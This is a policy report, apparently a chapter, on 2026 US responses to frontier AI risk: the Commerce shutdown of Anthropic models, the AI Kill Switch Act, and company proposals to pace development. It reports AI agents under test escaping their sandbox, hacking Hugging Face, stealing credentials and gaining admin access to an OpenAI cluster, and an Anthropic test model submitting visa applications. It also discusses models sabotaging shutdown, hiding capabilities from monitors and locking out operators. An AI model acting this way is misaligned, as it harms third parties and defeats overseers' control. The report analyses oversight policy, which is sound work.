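Lutnick signed the letter under Commerce Department powers, but the administration's new AI policies had prepared other agencies for this work. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes that neither the June 2 order nor the June 5 national security memorandum gave BIS any role. Commerce could act faster alone than several departments could together, but nobody outside it had to check the decision first.

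The letter set no end date for the restrictions and no conditions for lifting them. On June 18, members of Congress were still asking who would decide to lift them. The restrictions ended through private negotiation, which was quicker than a lawsuit but gave other companies no precedent to rely on.

Secrecy made this worse, because "is informed" letters are normally confidential and the public saw the text only because Bloomberg published it on June 16. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* urged Commerce to publish guidance on the threat, the steps that would resolve it and the likelihood of similar action against other models. Without such guidance, some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already designated a supply-chain risk.

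### Who paid for the shutdown

Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Those users lost access without notice, as did businesses that had built the model into their work. Legion said its Canadian teams' loss of access had significantly affected its business.

Cyber defenders had more at stake because partners were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems. The shutdown interrupted that work while attackers could still use other models. The security expert Katie Moussouris, whom Anthropic had asked to assess Amazon's research, concluded that the controls harmed US cybersecurity. That judgement depends on the jailbreak being minor. If the jailbreak had given criminals the full hacking ability of Mythos, interrupting defenders' work for two weeks could have been reasonable.

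Allied governments had also been relying on Mythos to check critical systems. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out a contradiction with the national security memorandum of June 5, which aimed to ensure that no company could switch off an AI system that American forces depend on. A week later, Washington compelled a company to switch off one that America's allies relied on. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on foreign technology could be "unplugged overnight".

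The partial reopening on June 26 restored access only for American organisations. Four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating the return of Mythos to its other partners, including those abroad.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The White House continued to negotiate with AI companies over the summer. In August it was working with them on confidential safety measures while lawmakers criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). On September 29, executives from major AI companies signed a voluntary accord calling for stronger internal controls and reviews of their models. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI.

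Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, on Truth Social on October 4. Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) describes its job as coordinating federal work on AI and the government's dealings with companies, consumers and other groups. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

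The SI Force is a presidential task force to which Congress has given no power over AI companies, so a binding order would still have to come from an agency with its own legal authority. None of the task force's four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which issued the June order.

*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force took its first "action" after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. Its charter, adopted on October 15, gave it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle rapid AI progress. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. Those topics go beyond the June 2 order, which concentrated on cyber capabilities.

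On December 3 the six companies that had signed the accord (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- **By December 31, 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By January 31, 2027:** put minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

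The companies have to hire auditors by the end of the year, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord also does not specify which "critical areas" the new controls must monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面* (2026). An auditor with access to internal models could notice a danger that the public would not see. But the pledges are voluntary, so a company could limit that access or ignore the findings without breaking any law.

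The government's testers have meanwhile lost some independence. CAISI has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. If the government restricts another model, it may be even harder for outsiders to learn what the testers found.

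### Whether a release now needs approval

No federal rule requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, but in practice the government can delay a release by asking. In late June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and shared the partners' names with officials. The company called this a short-term step towards wider availability.

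When asked in July how the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process. That threat is effective even though its legal basis is doubtful, because a company that went to court could lose weeks of sales while waiting for a ruling. Anthropic chose to negotiate and had both models back online within three weeks.

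Cooperating with government testing doesn't guarantee that a model will stay online, since Fable had been tested before its launch. Developers also can't learn what officials expect from public rules. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

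## The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 21, 2026, three weeks after Fable 5 came back online, OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order an AI company to slow or shut down a model. The Commerce Department had improvised that power from export rules in June. The bill's text might not apply to either event, though its sponsors presented it as a response to both.

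### The break-in at Hugging Face

The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability (OpenAI, 2026). According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company used only in-house drove most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun offering to outside partners, played a smaller part.

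The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks shared their discoveries, got onto the internet and looked for the answers. On July 11 they began running code on Hugging Face's servers, and over the next few days they obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some agents refused to take part. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

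Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. The company found no tampering with its public models, but it had to rebuild compromised machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

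OpenAI's customers lost no data or service. The company locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. Neither company gave a dollar figure for the damage.

### Which companies and systems the bill covers

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 U.S. House bill, would add a section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency.

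The bill applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of compute at US cloud prices. A company has duties under the bill if it meets three conditions:

- It operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one.
- It makes the technology available to third parties through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

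The first condition could cover a large software company that builds its product on another developer's model. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

The third condition is ambiguous because "such technology" could mean one model or all of a company's large models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so it had no revenue in 2025. If officials had to count each model's revenue separately, Fable 5 would have been exempt until at least January 2027, and every new model would be exempt during its first months on the market, when its developer knows least about how it behaves in use.

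CISA could fix this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and then every year. It would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the systems' capabilities and how developers make the weights available. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that CISA would also decide which incidents count, but the text Lieu posted doesn't give it the power to change the definition of an incident.

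### Four kinds of incident

A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", and the Secretary could issue an order only after determining that one had occurred. Any of four events would qualify, provided it happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing":

- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
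- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It enters a "loss-of-control scenario", meaning that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill gives four examples of a loss-of-control scenario: an AI system disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting, changes safety restrictions without permission, subverts monitoring, or gains unauthorised access to its own weights.

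Only the second kind of incident requires that someone has been harmed. This is a large improvement on California's SB 53, under which most reports come after an injury or death. But the fourth kind is so broad that it could include ordinary faults, because the bill sets no minimum level of danger. For example, a customer service agent that gave unauthorised refunds to raise its satisfaction ratings would be pursuing an unintended goal.

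The list omits several serious emergencies. A foreign spy stealing a model's weights would not trigger the bill, although a model obtaining its own weights would. A test showing that a model could help build a biological weapon would not trigger it either, nor would a sudden speed-up in AI research.

### From throttling to shutdown

CISA would have 90 days to write rules requiring companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, or suspend particular accounts and patterns of use that the company or the Secretary considered risky. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have imposed a similar duty on developers but would not have given officials the power to order a halt.

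In writing the rules, CISA must also consider requiring tools for a graduated response, which companies could use when there was credible evidence that an incident might happen:

- slowing the model down, or limiting its users or compute
- disabling or restricting one of its capabilities
- suspending it
- shutting it down
- moving services that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version

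The June order did not include these intermediate steps. Limiting a single capability, for instance, might have kept Fable available for everything except cybersecurity. However, CISA only has to consider these steps and could require nothing more than an off switch.

After an incident, the Secretary may order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither can veto the order. Lieu's *AI is already too powerful* (2026) describes shutdown as a last resort for when milder restrictions would not be enough, but the Act does not require officials to try those restrictions first.

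A company that receives an order must carry it out, preserve the model's weights and activity records, and notify users where practicable. It can challenge the order, but must comply in the meantime:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
| Secretary decides | 5 days after the request; silence counts as a refusal |
| Company asks the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. to review the order | 60 days after the order |

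A company could therefore expect an answer from the department within a week. The court has no deadline, although the bill does not forbid it from suspending the order while it considers the case. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, also without a deadline. The bill does not limit how long an order lasts or specify what a company must do to have it lifted, so a shutdown could end through private negotiation, as one did in June.

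The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Penalties require notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A company that earns $10 billion a year from a model takes in about $27 million a day, so it could lose more by obeying a shutdown order than by paying the fine. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue for a court order, and that threat is probably a stronger deterrent.

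Under an exception to the penalties, a technical defect does not count as a violation if the company fixes it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose off switch failed in an emergency could repair it four weeks later and argue that it had never broken the rule. The bill does not require regular tests that would reveal such a defect earlier, though CISA could perhaps add them in its rules.

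### Would the Hugging Face intrusion qualify?

*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that the copy of the bill Lieu posted is dated July 13. That was three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI identified its models as the source. The drafters therefore probably did not have the intrusion in mind, and the bill as introduced kept the two provisions that fit it worst.

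The first is the exclusion for testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to a structured test they were taking. A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that everything they did was part of that test. The government could reply that the test took place in OpenAI's isolated environment and that a break-in at another company was outside it. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports the government's reading, because it requires a "controlled environment". But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a court would have to settle the question.

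Some of the earlier behaviour might qualify more easily because it happened during training, which is not obviously a kind of testing. The agents first communicated without permission and reached the internet during training runs in May and June. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. If that had started the 15-day reporting period, a report would have been due by mid-June, about four weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face.

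The second difficulty is that OpenAI never offered the main model, a research model, to anyone. The bill covers a company if it offers "such technology" to third parties and earns enough from it. If that phrase refers to all of OpenAI's large models together, the bill would almost certainly cover OpenAI, including its research model. If it refers to each model separately, the research model would be exempt. Under the second reading, GPT-5.6 Sol would meet the availability requirement but not the revenue requirement, because it had no revenue in 2025.

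The type of incident is a smaller obstacle. Nobody died, and there is no public evidence of $100 million in damage, although the bill does not specify whether delays to OpenAI's own research would count as damage. But OpenAI described the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, a description close to the bill's definition of loss of control.

The intrusion was a covered incident on the reading most favourable to the government, but the narrowest reading excludes it for two separate reasons. CISA could remove one by extending its definitions to models that companies use internally, but only Congress could rewrite the testing exclusion. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), a CNBC report on the website of Lieu's office, notes that models from Anthropic and Meta had also hacked other companies during cybersecurity tests, so the same dispute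 would probably come up again.

Some exclusion is reasonable because developers deliberately try to provoke deception and resistance to shutdown in tests, and a law that treated every instance they found as an emergency would discourage this testing. Congress could keep this protection by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

Even with better wording, an order would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, which had contained the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. A government department is unlikely to determine that an incident has occurred, consult two others and issue an order that quickly. The duty to maintain a shutdown capability would therefore be more useful in a fast attack than the emergency power, which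 would matter more if a company refused to act or wanted to restart too soon.

The bill fits the June shutdown of Fable and Mythos even less well. Lieu's office says the bill addresses models with "insufficient guardrails" (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). But Amazon's researchers found Fable's flaw by testing the model, and no one has shown that it harmed anybody, hid anything or pursued a goal of its own. On the public facts, the Secretary could not have ordered Fable offline under the bill, and the Commerce Department would still have had to rely on export rules.

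### Could an attacker use the switch?

The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares a mandatory off switch to a backdoor. In 1993 the National Security Agency developed the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that gave the government guaranteed access to private communications. A year later researchers found a serious flaw in that access system. The piece acknowledges that the risks differ, since the chip endangered people's privacy and an off switch endangers the availability of a service. It warns that attackers could use the switch to disable AI systems that banks, power grids and water companies depend on.

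The comparison is weak for models that run on their developer's servers. Anthropic took Fable offline within hours although no law required it to have a switch. The bill also gives the government no direct access. The Secretary would send an order to the company, whose staff would carry it out.

However, a single control that can stop a widely used model at once would be a valuable target for hackers, and the bill sets no security standard for it. The model could also interfere with the control. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes an AI system changing the passwords on its own servers and locking out its operators, but dismisses such scenarios as science fiction. They are more plausible now that OpenAI's agents have gained administrator access to one of the company's clusters. A reliable switch would have to use separate credentials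 and equipment that the model could not reach.

Engineers can also limit the damage by building switches that can stop less at once. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can stop a single request, session or agent, or a company's whole account, by blocking the credentials that agents need. It also describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security for AI chips that would run only with valid authorisation. Such chips, which H.R. 9917 does not require, would be much closer to CyberScoop's backdoor because someone outside the data centre could stop them.

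### Damage to services that depend on a model

Even a shutdown that works as intended could do harm. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the problem of business continuity, and CyberScoop predicts that foreign governments will hesitate to use American agents that the US government can turn off. Foreign unease was already evident in July. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on American technology, according to *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), a Politico article that Lieu's office reposted.

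Lieu's main answer is that the response would be graduated, unlike the June order. He compares a shutdown order to a recall of contaminated food or defective cars. But a shutdown is more likely than a food recall to interrupt essential services such as electricity, and the bill's protection for those services has a gap. CISA must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but the Secretary does not have to consider it when issuing an order. The order must be proportionate to the incident, but this requirement does not mention the harm that the shutdown itself might cause. A simple amendment could require the Secretary to consider that harm.

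Companies could also prepare a substitute model in case an emergency order takes their usual one offline. Hugging Face needed a substitute for a different reason. When it tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked its requests because the material looked like hacking. It used an open-weight model on its own computers instead, and now advises other companies to have one ready before an incident.

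Lieu also denies that the bill would hold back innovation, saying it does not slow companies down as they build their models. This is largely true, since companies would not need permission under it to train or release a model. His office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a mandatory shutdown capability. The poll result does not show how many would support giving a cabinet secretary the power to use that capability.

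### Downloaded models and unclear rules

Lieu told CNBC that the bill would not affect open-weight models as currently written, and called their spread beyond the developer's control "a difficult problem". He did not rule out including them in an alert system later. This gap will matter more over time. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to soon match the abilities its agents used in July.

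Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that kill switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who decides, what goes offline and when a shutdown is justified. H.R. 9917 specifies who decides, but it doesn't fix what goes offline, because officials can choose among measures. It is vaguest about when a shutdown is justified, since a minor loss of control and a global attack could both lead to an order, and only the word "proportionate" distinguishes the two cases.

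CyberScoop also argues that the bill gives CISA too much discretion over what counts as a frontier AI risk, and that revenue and compute are poor measures of danger. It favors mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability rules. Those measures would help prevent an emergency, but a government that adopted all of them would still need a way to respond if they failed.

### The bill's prospects

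Several advocacy groups support the bill, including ControlAI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. House Democrats elected him caucus chair on November 18, which will give him more influence over the agenda when they take control of the House in January.

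A separate proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act, has already stalled in the Senate. On September 16 its sponsor, Louisiana Republican John Kennedy, asked the chamber to pass it without a formal vote, which any single senator can prevent. Fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked the request (Touchberry, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, 2026). Paul warned that Congress could kill innovation by acting before it understood the technology, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*. Kennedy had defended his bill as a short-term step because Congress was unlikely to agree on anything broader soon, according to a Politico report quoted in Mark's *AI kill switch bill is dead* (2026).

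President Trump may be a larger obstacle. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him in September as still opposed to regulation. Before the midterm elections, he said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) suggests that he might have to reconsider on AI, where there is support in both parties. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress begins in January, Lieu and Moran will have to reintroduce it.

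## What AI companies ask governments to prepare

The AI Kill Switch Act would probably cover OpenAI and Anthropic, among other companies. Both published their own proposals for a federal law in early June 2026, before the shutdown of Fable 5 and the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI wanted the government to test the most capable models but leave release decisions to developers. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block a model. It later proposed a narrower version of that power, and then a broader one.

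### OpenAI's federal blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), dated June 2, would turn the common requirements of state laws in California, New York and Illinois into federal duties. Developers would have to:

- evaluate their models for severe risks, including loss of control and progress towards recursive self-improvement, and explain how they manage the risks that remain
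- publish safety frameworks and transparency reports
- hire an independent auditor every year, if they are large
- report critical safety incidents involving deployed models
- protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders
- protect employees who report serious concerns

The incident duty applies only to deployed models, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, which came mainly from an in-house model.

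Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would evaluate the most capable models before their public release and recommend safeguards. It could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings, explain its response and decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

The blueprint gives the government almost no role in an emergency. It mentions "model-containment playbooks" once, in a list of ideas for agencies to study. It also calls for better rapid-response systems and for democracies to coordinate after serious incidents, but it would not let any official order a halt. If CAISI found that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, it could recommend a fix and rely on publicity or later penalties and lawsuits to persuade the developer.

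OpenAI's plan does more to detect a rapid gain in capability. Outside assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine companies' internal systems, their security and their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and report to CAISI. Officials would then learn about models that a company had no plans to release.

The federal law would override state laws that address the same frontier risks. It could therefore prevent California from adopting the shutdown power that state officials recommended in November, and it would not create a federal shutdown power.

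### The missing measurements

In a line-by-line review for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) found that the blueprint's main requirements depend on things that don't exist yet, including agreed ways to measure recursive self-improvement and loss of control, and a body of certified assessors. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the measurements later, together with the companies it would be measuring.

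The blueprint also leaves several legal terms undefined. The duties on evaluation and whistleblowing and the liability for harm all depend on one of them, "severe risk". Khan compares "critical safety incident" with a similar term in a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks. That term still had no settled definition four years after Congress passed the law.

The order of the steps could make this worse. Congress can cancel state laws in a day, but CAISI might need years to build tests and hire people. If Congress cancelled the laws first, California's working rules would disappear before their replacement was ready. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until CAISI had completed a set number of evaluations.

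Khan also points out that the release deadline means the evaluation can only be as strong as CAISI's capacity allows. She suggests that, with roughly five frontier developers, the government might do better to run the assessments itself than to wait for a private assessment industry to form.

### Anthropic's case for a blocking power

Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework and an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes that qualified outsiders test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse the model's release.

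Anthropic's summary of the framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, limits the rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by developers that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Congress could override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework.

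The framework treats the blocking power mainly as a check on release and says much less about what to do with a system that has escaped. Anthropic concedes that its ideas for loss of control and automated research are less developed than those for biology and cybersecurity. It lists tools for detecting, containing and shutting down escaped systems as promising research directions.

Amodei also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Two days later, Anthropic received the Commerce Department's unexplained order restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

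### The October draft bill

In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

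These figures resemble the ones in California's SB 53, which uses them to help decide what a company must assess and report. Anthropic's draft uses them to decide what the government may stop. It is reasonable to demand more evidence for a halt than for a report, but "imminent" could be very hard to prove. A test might show that a model can help design a dangerous virus without showing that anyone is about to try.

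A block would require several steps:

1. An independent evaluator, whom the developer may pay, finds an imminent risk and reports it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
2. Commerce prepares its own detailed case and asks a federal court in Washington, D.C., to block the model.
3. A judge decides.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

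The procedure is poorly suited to an emergency. An evaluator could take longer to report a danger than Wasil and colleagues allow for the entire initial response. The draft would also block faster routes. According to the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, no other federal agency could halt a frontier model on its own, and Hashim reports that state legislatures and courts couldn't suspend one over catastrophic risks.

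Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved after its experience in June. But Congress could protect companies without making officials wait for the court, by letting an order take effect at once and expire after a few days unless a judge extended it.

Hashim considers Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that sets standards for evaluators. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what makes a model safe. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. However, Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

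The bill only partly matches Anthropic's June framework, although the company's spokesperson said it represented the framework's proposals. The framework called for safeguards on the blocking power and allowed governments to start with a lighter approach. But it would have let them act on a "significant" risk, without requiring the danger to be imminent.

After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on overriding state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections.

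### Slowing the frontier

Meanwhile, Amodei had begun to say that testing models was not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical group. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

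The essay proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators employee-level access. Developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government support where the law makes such cooperation difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei later praised the White House for moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, similar to the private channel that players in RAND's exercises wanted.

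A second essay followed on November 30. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. It sets out five principles for legislation, which Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarises:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess a frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release.
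- **Testing and auditing.** Government or licensed testers would examine models, with power to block internal training as well as releases.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside the companies, like the supervisors that regulators place in banks.
- **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- **Capability thresholds.** A company could not train or deploy a more capable model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

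This goes well beyond Anthropic's earlier proposals, because officials could act before a company had a product to release:

| Anthropic's position | When the government could block a model | What it could block | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| June framework | Significant risk of catastrophe, after outside assessment | Release | Overridden only by an equally strong federal law |
| October draft | Imminent risk above the damage or casualty threshold, if a judge agrees | Release or use | Largely overridden on frontier safety |
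| November principles | Failed tests, or capability ahead of safety | Release and internal training | States free to go further in most areas |

According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the November essay also insists that obeying a federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. But the November essay is an outline, whereas the October draft, despite its weaknesses, specified who would have to prove what in court.

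### How much a waiting period would slow research

Amodei suggests a legal wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes partly to pressure from investors. During those 14 days, the company can use a frontier-advancing model for safety and security work but will not use it for research on making later models more capable.

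A wait delays research by less than its full length because staff can keep working with the previous model. If a new model would double the speed of research, a 14-day wait would delay research by seven days, since researchers would do in 14 days what would take seven with the new model. A 90-day wait would delay it by 45 days. If the new model would make research ten times faster, the delays would be about 13 and 81 days. The rule therefore delays research most when the new model is the largest improvement over the old one.

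In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. He imagines six more generations of Anthropic's Claude models after recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would give governments at most 84 days, compared with at most 12 to 18 months for six waits of 60 to 90 days. Häggström wants development to stop altogether, so he would probably find even the longer waits too short.

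The rule would also need a test for "significantly more capable". Without one, a company could train a series of slightly better models and never have to wait. Inspectors would have to distinguish capability research from safety research, which is difficult when the same technique makes a model both more reliable and more useful.

Embedded evaluators could help with both problems. In October, METR agreed with Anthropic to assess the company's models and safety practices. In November, METR reported that AI assistance was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast.

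### The employees' letter and other developers

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 28 employees' letter that the Institute for Progress plan responded to, asks for less than Amodei's plan does. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that the signatories want the US government to help prepare tools for a slowdown, not to impose one now. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed the letter. Microsoft employees also signed, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026).

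OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces its statement, in which OpenAI accepts that the world may one day need to slow frontier development and offers to help with work led by the US government. The statement gives the government a larger role than OpenAI's June blueprint did, but still no specific power.

Other developers have mostly offered support in principle. Parekh reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed Amodei's September call within hours. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that leaders of Google DeepMind and Microsoft joined those of Anthropic and OpenAI in early December. Meta's clearest connection to these proposals is the employees who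 signed the letter. This support leaves open what should trigger a slowdown and who could order one.

Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. According to Huxiu, he called the choice between speed and safety a false one and said a company unsure of a model should go back and fix it. Developers would need fewer of Nvidia's chips if they slowed down.

### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, meaning that a company shapes regulation to serve itself. Karpf (2026) had made a related objection in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, the head of the leading company should not decide how fast every company develops AI. OpenAI also argues in its blueprint that no single company should set the pace.

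Critics usually accuse large companies of wanting rules that small rivals can't afford. Anthropic's June thresholds would exempt most of those rivals, since Huxiu counts only five companies that would meet them. But a company that grew past the thresholds would face heavy new costs, which could make it harder to compete with those five.

A company's interest is easier to see in particular clauses than in its general support for regulation. OpenAI's blueprint protects the company's control over releases, and the deadline protects its launch dates. Anthropic's October draft would have made another order like June's almost impossible. The tighter export controls Amodei calls for would hold back Chinese competitors, although he also has a security argument for them.

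Other clauses would burden the companies proposing them. OpenAI accepts liability for severe harm and opposes a blanket exemption. Amodei's November plan would let officials stop Anthropic's internal training, let states pass stricter laws and keep the company open to lawsuits. These provisions are hard to explain as regulatory capture, at least if they end up in a bill.

Anthropic has also accepted some limits on its work that no law requires. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, moved staff to safety work and paused the general release of new frontier models. But Amodei describes these steps as experiments, and the company can end them at any time.

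The difference between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 days it wants written into law is consistent with both self-interest and real concern. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how a company that slows down alone risks falling behind. A binding rule would remove that risk among American companies.

Washington has been slow to provide one. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that lawmakers and White House officials increasingly saw the industry's leaders as a political liability. Amodei's latest proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

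## Bills for a permanent federal regulator with blocking powers

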